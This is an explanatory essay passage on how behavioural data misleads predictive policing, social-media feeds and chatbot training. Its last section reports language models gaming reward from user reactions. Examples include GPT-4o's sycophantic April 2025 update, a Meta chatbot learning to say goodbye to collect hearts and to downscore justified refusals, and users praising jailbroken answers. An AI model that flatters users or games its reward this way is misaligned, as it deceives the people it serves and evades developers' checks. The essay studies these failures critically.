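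However, this outcome can take extremely long to emerge. Ignoring chance, the share of black balls in this example would need about 7,000 recorded crimes to reach 60%, and more than a trillion to reach 90%. So when areas have similar crime rates, the proof is a poor guide to the next few years, and the imbalance in the original records matters more. Larger differences in crime speed up the process, as does discarding old records, which PredPol does. The researchers simulated an urn that lost 1% of its balls a day, using estimated drug use for the two Oakland areas with the most records. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the first area, which should have received 56.7% of them.

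The model so far includes only *discovered incidents*, the crimes that officers find while on patrol. Police data also include *reported incidents*, such as burglaries that residents phone in, which can enter the records even if no officer is nearby. If both kinds have equal weight and reports reflect true crime rates, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. For Oakland's two areas, it gives the first about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. Reports remove most of the runaway effect in this case. But this result assumes that residents of different areas are equally likely to report a crime, and New Yorkers' complaints about street trees give reason to doubt that.

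Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards more of the incidents discovered in areas that officers visit more. Suppose an officer goes to area A on 900 days out of 1,000 and to area B on the other 100, and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps each crime from A with a probability of 10% and each crime from B with a probability of 90%, so on average nine from each area remain and the records correctly show equal crime.

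In simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true rates. The same filter worked on PredPol's algorithm, although the predictions remained noisy. Police could apply the filter without changing the software, because it changes only the input data. But it corrects only for how often officers visit an area, and it assumes that they find and record crime equally well everywhere. If officers in A recorded twice as many incidents as officers elsewhere for the same amount of crime, the corrected data would still show twice as much crime in A. The researchers accept that their solution may fail if that assumption is false.

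### PredPol's reply and the Los Angeles trial

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company did not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, MacDonald said that for this reason it used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. Oakland did not use PredPol at the time, so the simulation did not show what the software had done there.

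Two years later, PredPol's founders published evidence from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The trial randomly assigned either the algorithm or a police analyst to choose the boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used only reported crimes.

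Black, Latino and White people made up similar shares of arrests whether an algorithm or analysts drew the map, with no statistically significant difference. Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but more crime also took place there. Arrests per crime were about the same under both kinds of map in two divisions. In the third, the rate was lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analysts' boxes.

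This is useful evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial mix of arrests much worse than the analysts did, but it doesn't show that either was fair. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, the trial could not show whether police arrested Black and Latino people out of proportion to their offending, and it did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial was also a poor test for feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated at random in the same divisions, so any extra records that resulted from one were available to the other.

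The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the non-profit behind the Oakland study, had already answered the point about drug crime in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The group explains that the Oakland data were crime reports, which included incidents without an arrest and so resembled PredPol's own inputs. It argues that any police data will be uneven, whether because of patrols or because some communities report more than others. It adds that the feedback simulation holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong, since extra discoveries make any starting data less representative.

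Both sides are partly right. Police records are uneven for burglary as well as drugs, and leaving out drug crime doesn't change how willing people are to call the police. But a burglary report usually starts with a victim, so it depends much less on patrols than a drug arrest does. The urn model implies much weaker feedback for such crimes, and the 200-fold gap in Oakland is weak evidence about burglary predictions.

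### What PredPol predicted in practice

In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation, published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual predictions, which the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server. The Markup compared 5.9 million predictions, made for 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021, with census data on small groups of city blocks.

The areas with the most predictions had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their cities or counties as a whole. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most White residents lived in areas that received fewer predictions than the median area, or none. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, low-income households were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas.

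These figures show who would have seen more patrols if police had followed the software. The Markup had no separate measure of crime in each area, so the figures don't show that the predictions were wrong. Victims in poorer areas may report more burglaries because more burglaries happen there. The company used a version of this argument to reject a change to its algorithm. A study led by one of its founders had estimated that, in Indianapolis, the software would have given Latino areas two to four times as much patrol as White areas, and had found a way to reduce the difference that made the predictions somewhat less accurate. The chief executive said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

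Whether extra patrols protect or burden residents depends partly on what officers do when they arrive. The Markup could learn little about this because nearly every department refused to provide records of how officers had responded to predictions. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in a predicted area were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or followed them without making more arrests. Either way, the unchanged rates are evidence against a strong feedback loop through arrests in those departments.

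The simulations show that a loop can arise if officers follow the maps, find extra crime there and feed the records back into the software. Only field data can show whether these conditions hold in practice, and how often. A good test would assign whole districts to one system for a year or more, so that each built up its own records, and would survey residents about crimes the police never recorded. The Los Angeles trial had random assignment and The Markup had real predictions, but neither had separate records or a survey.

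### Crime prediction in 2026

Police have dropped some of these systems. Richmond, California, did not renew its PredPol contract after finding no evidence that the software worked, and police in Burbank stopped relying on it after officers complained of low morale. But crime prediction continues, and some of the newest US systems are used to select drivers for police to stop. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol system that searches licence-plate records for suspicious driving patterns and flags vehicles for officers to pull over. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police.

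Systems that flag drivers for police stops are closer to the urn model without reported incidents than burglary maps are. No victim reports contraband in a passing car, so officers learn what is in a car only if they stop it. If an agency used the results of its stops to update the system, the new data would include nothing about drivers the system had never flagged.

Opinion on place-based prediction is less hostile than the Oakland study might suggest. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 overview, calls the most transparent forms a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the few places where crime concentrates and has strong evidence behind it. It describes other applications' results as more mixed and recommends that police confirm a tool works and add safeguards. This advice is reasonable, but a police force that checks its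 predictions only against its own records will miss the errors described here.

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

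The word "solely" leaves much outside the ban. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains how the European Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret it:

- A system may support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity.
- If a developer adds other information to a profile to escape the ban, that information must be real, substantial and meaningful.
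- Predictions about places fall outside the ban if they do not profile individuals.
- The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security.

Systems that predict individual offending but escape the ban count as high-risk, and must meet other requirements, including human oversight.

The ban applies most clearly to lists of people who a computer predicts will offend. In 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit further crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that the department had used arrest data and locations to draw up a "heat list" of about 400 people, which included McDaniel. An EU police force could not lawfully use such a list if it was based on profiling alone. The force could still use a map like PredPol's, and a court could still consider a rearrest score alongside the facts of a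 defendant's case.

The ban therefore restricts how authorities may use predictions about people, but it does not address whether arrests are a good label for the predictions it still allows. The Commission does warn in its guidelines that historical crime data can perpetuate bias.

A Dutch case suggests why this matters for the tools that remain legal. The country's probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. An investigation found that OxRec misjudged this risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and could lead to discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it.

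## Do clicks and watch time show what people want?

Social media companies' software logs what users do as they do it. Developers call behaviour such as a click, a purchase or a minute of viewing *implicit feedback* when they treat it as a sign of preference. *BPR* (2012), which introduced a method for ranking products and videos from such data, points out that it is much easier to collect than ratings, because users don't have to express their tastes. Almost every information system already has some. A feed trained on implicit feedback learns to predict what people will do with a post or video, which may differ from whether they will be glad to have seen it.

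### How a feed ranks posts

A typical feed predicts how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it or hiding it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(repost) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

X, formerly Twitter, describes its "For You" feed in these terms. The logs supply the labels for the probabilities, because they record whether the user liked or replied to the post, but they can't supply the weights, which express how much the company values each action.

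In 2023 Twitter published weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Social Media Today. The table applies these weights to two invented posts.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255 |
| A politician's insult | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.56 |

The photo would attract more than three times as many reactions as the insult, but the insult gets more than twice the score. If all three weights were 1, the photo would score 0.23 and the insult 0.07. If only the weight for replies changed, the insult would score higher whenever that weight was above about 3.3.

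Companies revise these weights often. X released its working weights in August 2026 as part of a larger code release (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it. By early December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like was worth 0.708 points and a "not interested" response −55.72, so a 1% chance of a "not interested" response cancelled a 79% chance of a like. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly the code it publishes.

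Facebook's short-video feed depends more on viewing. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten significant predictions used in the ranking. Seven are about viewing, such as whether the user will watch a video to the end or continue to another one. The other three are whether the user will like a video, hide it or ask to see fewer like it.

### Why a click is not a preference

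People can click only on things they have looked at, and they look at the top of a list more often than the bottom. A common model therefore writes a click as examination times attraction:

P(click) = P(user looks at this position) × P(user clicks, having looked)

In the model, the chance that a user looks at an item depends only on its position, and the chance that a user who sees it clicks depends only on the item. Suppose that 90% of users look at the first position and 15% look at the tenth. If 10% of the people who see the item in first place click on it, it gets clicks from 9% of all users. If 30% of the people who see the item in tenth place click on it, it gets clicks from only 4.5%. Click counts therefore make the first-place item look twice as popular, even though people who see the tenth-place item are three times as likely to click on it.

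The examination rate, or how often users look at an item, affects click data in the same way that the recording rate affects hospital files. A service that ranked by raw clicks would leave the first item at the top, where it would keep collecting more clicks. Dividing each item's click rate by its examination rate would recover the true order, but this doesn't work for items the service never shows. *PIE* (2023) describes this risk at Facebook Watch, a video service with more than 1.25 billion monthly viewers, where most training labels could come from items the system had already recommended.

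People sometimes click out of curiosity, anger or habit, so a click does not always show a preference. In *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, young people described engaging with posts because they were worried, disagreed or wanted to support somebody, and then seeing more posts like them. They could not see how the platforms had processed their actions, so their accounts are better evidence of why people engage than of how the algorithms responded.

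Clicks also don't measure how much users value qualities they can't see. *The Missing Link* gives the example of whether somebody has checked an article's facts. Readers who care about this can't show it by clicking if the feed doesn't indicate which articles have been checked. The paper adds that this doesn't mean the algorithm conflicts with everything its users want.

A misleading headline can get people to click before they know what is behind it, but it is harder for it to keep them watching for ten minutes, so watch time is a better measure than clicks in this respect. However, watch time depends on how long the video is, and people stare at things they would not choose to see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns that ranking by passive behaviour, such as pausing over a post, amplifies material that people can't help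 looking at. It argues that negative feedback such as "not interested" is better, because it at least lets users teach the system what they don't want.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Researchers need a measure other than behaviour to check whether a feed gives people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked users directly for their study *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

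The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they now felt about their own political opponents. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick out the most striking results afterward.

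The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation of the chronological tweets, a measure of how much they varied. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
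| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with chronological order. But people only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. If time spent showed what people wanted, they should have clearly preferred the algorithm's tweets. It is also hard to blame the anger on whom people follow, since the chronological tweets came only from accounts they had chosen.

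Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. For each user, they scored roughly twenty tweets as 1 (wanted), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (not wanted) and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

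Ranking by stated preference may therefore favour politics that the reader already agrees with. About half of the tweets available to the simulation were there only because the engagement algorithm had picked them, so the simulation exaggerates this effect if people would welcome civil tweets from opponents. The problem also seems fixable. Many tweets had equal scores, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead broke ties by ranking hostile tweets lower, attacks on opponents became much rarer and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

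The participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats, and they had to read every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested longer exposure by randomly assigning American users of the site to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but had no significant effect on how much people disliked the other side.

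### Are replies to blame?

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which behaviour misleads the algorithm. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They collected the users' feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values that each post expressed. They then checked whether the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that expressed the values the user held.

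The match between posts and people's values was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, at 0.30. The algorithm's choices among those posts were slightly negatively correlated with their values, at −0.15. The match also depended on how people had engaged with a post.

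| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to. Replies were only 6.8% of their engagement, but Twitter's published weights had counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a like. The algorithm would then promote more such posts, get more angry replies and learn from those too.

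The explanation is plausible, but the study is observational and did not test it. The researchers had labelled values for only 961 engagement events, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the result for replies rests on about 65 events. The weights dated from the year before. Replies can't explain everything, because the posts Republicans replied to matched their values slightly, while the posts the algorithm promoted to them did not. In the researchers' replication, the algorithm's choices matched Republicans' values slightly (0.04) and again conflicted with Democrats' (−0.20).

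Stanford's summary of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), overstates the finding. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but people in the study mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. It also claims that the feed drifts further from users' concerns as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, which a study of one algorithm over two months could not establish.

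Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the explanation. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. Bier said that X had since given much more weight to replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, but X can see far more replies than the researchers could.

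If Bier is right, X greatly improved the feed by changing a weight, without asking users anything new. Mick reports that X has since started labeling posts that fish for replies, and that its code describes these posts as earning no points for the replies. One of the switches involved is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the change was live.

### What happens when a feed hides toxic posts?

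Another group of researchers changed what people saw and measured what they did. In the summer of 2022, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension, as one of the researchers recounts in ProMarket. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, including any text that an algorithm predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This threshold is low enough that most readers would have found some of the hidden posts acceptable.

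On Facebook, people in this group spent about 9% less time a day and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across all three sites, an index of time, clicks, posts and other activity fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. People made up some of the difference by spending more time on other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

A feed designed to maximise time spent would therefore tend to keep showing toxic posts. Time spent doesn't show whether users were better off without them, because people also spend less time on a site when it removes things they enjoy. The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 4,120 participants. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. If clicks showed enjoyment,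 people should have asked for less money to read the kind of posts they clicked on more. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure.

The loss of engagement may also depend on how a site handles such posts. Milli and colleagues cite another experiment, in which moving hostile political posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much they liked and shared. Moving posts down is a milder change than hiding them, and likes and shares may not respond the same way as time spent.

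### Meta's survey of Reels viewers

Companies can also ask users what they want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use those predictions in ranking. A 2019 paper described YouTube doing this.

Meta published the most detailed recent account, about Facebook Reels, in January 2026. Each day, the company asks users in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It weights the thousands of daily answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse bias, and converts each one to a yes or a no.

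Meta used these answers to test the rules it had previously used to infer people's interests. When the rules classified a video as a match, the user agreed 48.3% of the time. This figure applies only to those rules, not to the whole ranking system, which combines many other predictions.

Precision means little unless the reader knows how many of the videos were matches. Meta doesn't give this number, but it can be calculated from the precision, the accuracy (the share of all videos classified correctly) and the recall (the share of real matches found). The figures for the old rules and for the new model both give about 39%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 surveyed videos, of which about 393 would be matches.

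| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos classified as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, users agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Picking videos at random would have given a precision of about 39%, so the earlier rules contained some information about people's interests. But they were correct for only 59.5% of videos, while always answering "no" would have been correct for about 61%.

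The new model is a small addition to the main ranking system. It takes the system's existing predictions about behaviour, adds other information about the user and the video, and estimates the probability that the user would answer yes. This lets Meta apply a few thousand answers to videos and people the survey didn't cover. Meta gives videos with a high estimate a modest boost in the ranking and moves those with a low one down. It also uses the estimates earlier, when it gathers videos to rank.

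Meta trained the model on survey answers, so the model was likely to predict them better than the old rules did. The live test, on more than 10 million users, is more informative. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This suggests that Meta had been showing people many videos that interested them less than others it could have chosen, and that correcting this did not reduce engagement.

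The survey is a limited measure of what people want. People can be very interested in videos that make them miserable, and the question is about interests, not whether watching was a good use of time. People also rate only videos that Reels has already shown them. It is also hard to tell how much the answers affect the ranking. Meta's June 2026 list of predictions doesn't mention the survey, but the list covers only some of the predictions the system uses.

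### The case for engagement data

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction. This overlooks the measurement problem, because answers, like clicks, are records that some people are more likely to leave than others. Suppose half of a video's viewers like it, and 4% of those who like it answer the survey, compared with 2% of the rest. Two thirds of the answers will then be positive. Weighting the answers by traits such as age or how often people use the service corrects this only if satisfied and dissatisfied people who share those traits are equally likely to answer.

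When asked what they want, people may also describe the person they would like to be. Someone who says in a survey that they want documentaries may spend every evening watching comedies and enjoy them. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, partly because stated preferences can fail to predict behaviour and respondents may give the answers they think the researcher wants. A feed built on people's stated ideals could also be narrow. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ranked posts by the values users said they held and got feeds quite different from the engagement-based ones. Epstein, who also worked on that project, told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers.

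People can idealise their behaviour less easily than their survey answers, because watching for an hour takes an hour and ticking a box takes almost no effort. Behavioural data is also plentiful enough to reveal tastes that survey designers wouldn't think to ask about. But other people can provoke behaviour, for example by writing posts designed to attract replies, and a single click takes little more effort than ticking a box. Behaviour that takes more effort is not always a better guide either, since replying takes more effort than pressing the like button, yet in the X study replies matched people's values less well than likes did.

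Surveys are too sparse to replace engagement data, so companies combine the two. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. A company funded by advertising has good reason to use surveys in that case, as Meta did when its engagement rose. It has much less reason when following the answers would produce a feed that people use less, and the 9% drop in time on Facebook suggests that removing toxic posts could be such a case.

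## What happens when language models are rewarded for users' reactions?

Chatbot companies log their users' behaviour too. A user may press a thumbs-up button, copy part of an answer, send another message or keep code that a model wrote, and developers can turn any of these reactions into a reward. Annotators paid to rate answers for training follow written guidelines and judge every answer or pair of answers they receive, whereas users react only when they feel like it, usually to a single answer, and for their own reasons.

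Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users' reactions cost the company nothing, fit its commercial interest in satisfied customers, and could help a model adapt to each person. But most of these reactions are ambiguous. People may copy an answer to use it or to ask a colleague what is wrong with it, and they may send another message because the conversation interests them or because the first answer failed.

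### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

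According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

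In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, so training favours flattery even though each signal's scores are the same as before. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

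Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models and said that this update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case is therefore good evidence that user reactions can contribute to a serious failure, but it can't establish how much of this one they caused.

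The failure got through OpenAI's checks partly because of how the company tested the update. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions of a product. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. The results were favourable, as were those of most of the company's automated evaluations. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

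An answer that gets a thumbs-up in training by flattering people will probably get one in a test too. The A/B test would therefore have looked good whether the update had made the model more useful or only more agreeable. Similarly, the hospital algorithm passed its checks because its developers compared its cost predictions with actual costs. The expert testers, whose judgement did not depend on users' approval, noticed a problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time. It promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

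### A live test that changed one weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot. The versions differed only in how much the reward depended on hearts, which users can leave on a message by pressing and holding it.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's feedback, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, because people who enjoy the chatbot tend to leave hearts and also come back.

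They then trained a reward model on a million responses, labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Users leave hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so nearly all the responses that people liked were also labelled 0. Developers of medical models similarly treat missing data as a negative result when they label untested patients as healthy.

Each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The table shows the results per million messages.

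| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts in the reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts but also produced about 74 extra goodbyes for each extra heart. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model had learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who were still talking. In one conversation it did so at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

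The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and heart reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may well have preferred this. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely react warmly to them. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because it was measured with a second reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, and part of it may have arisen simply because training for heart reactions left less room to improve anything else.

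Before this experiment, the hearts model seemed to predict users' reactions very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the rate at which users left hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues propose using the model to block bad releases, together with separate checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. Those checks are essential, because choosing a release by hearts alone would have meant picking the version that kept saying goodbye.

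### Why Meta stopped rewarding reactions directly

In a later project, researchers at Meta reached a more cautious conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained reward models to predict five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four biases that made such models easy to exploit.

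| Bias | How users behave | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | They ignore an early clarifying question and react to the final answer | To prefer wordy answers to questions |
| Ending bias | They press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery |
| Inconsistent ratios | They react positively at different rates in different activities, such as romantic role play and image generation | To recognise the activity instead of judging the answer |
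| Confounding context | They express satisfaction or annoyance earlier in the chat | To score the earlier mood instead of the latest answer |

The third bias is a case of unequal recording rates. If satisfied users press thumbs-up 4% of the time in romantic role play but only 1% in conversations about recipes, role play will look better even when the answers are equally good. A language model can't choose what its users want to talk about, but it could still raise its score by answering recipe questions in a romantic tone.

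Meta relied mainly on commissioned comparisons instead. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and the researchers removed pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis so the reward model wouldn't learn to judge by those. They could not control users' reactions this way. Annotators' judgments are also an imperfect standard. In one experiment, a reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, and with unanimous groups of three about 71% of the time.

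The twelfth version showed the danger of optimizing any learned reward too hard. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released the version, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

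Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason they stopped optimising user signals directly. The failure is weak evidence against those signals in particular, because the project's main reward came from annotators. The four biases are a better reason, and they match what happened with hearts.

Meta still uses two of the signals, thumbs-up and continued conversation, to help choose training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several responses, the reward models score them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits the damage, because a response must come from ordinary sampling and also do well on the other scores. But this method isn't safe by itself. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four responses at each step, and after thousands of steps their chatbot had learned to say goodbye. The low weight on reactions and the limit on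 win rates probably matter more than the selection method.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement, the project's stated goal. People chatted more, but as with social media feeds, engagement doesn't measure whether they were glad they did.

### What users praise

Users also react in words, by thanking a model or telling it what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such comments in two public collections of conversations. In the 108 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Nearly all of it was negative, such as corrections or rephrased requests.

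Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read examples, they found people congratulating a model for not refusing an improper request. In one collection, many of them were trying to *jailbreak* the model, or get it past its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of these failures to refuse. The size of the problem is uncertain because the larger analysis used a language model to find feedback, and that model had found only about 36% of the feedback in the hand-labelled conversations.

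Complaints seem more promising because they often state what the user wanted, but using them produced mixed results. The researchers had a stronger model write one answer from the original question alone and another by revising the original answer in light of the complaint. Even when the automatic judge could see the complaint, it chose the revised answer only 48% of the time. Training on the revised answers helped on a test of short questions written by people, but not on a test of longer, more complex ones. A complaint may accurately describe what one user wants but be a poor guide to what others want.

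People also approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over a personal decision. For example, Claude might confirm that a user is the victim of a conspiracy, or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

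This comparison doesn't prove that people liked the harmful parts. Such conversations are concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, where users may press thumbs-up more readily. Users also press it before most of the consequences occur. Some sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

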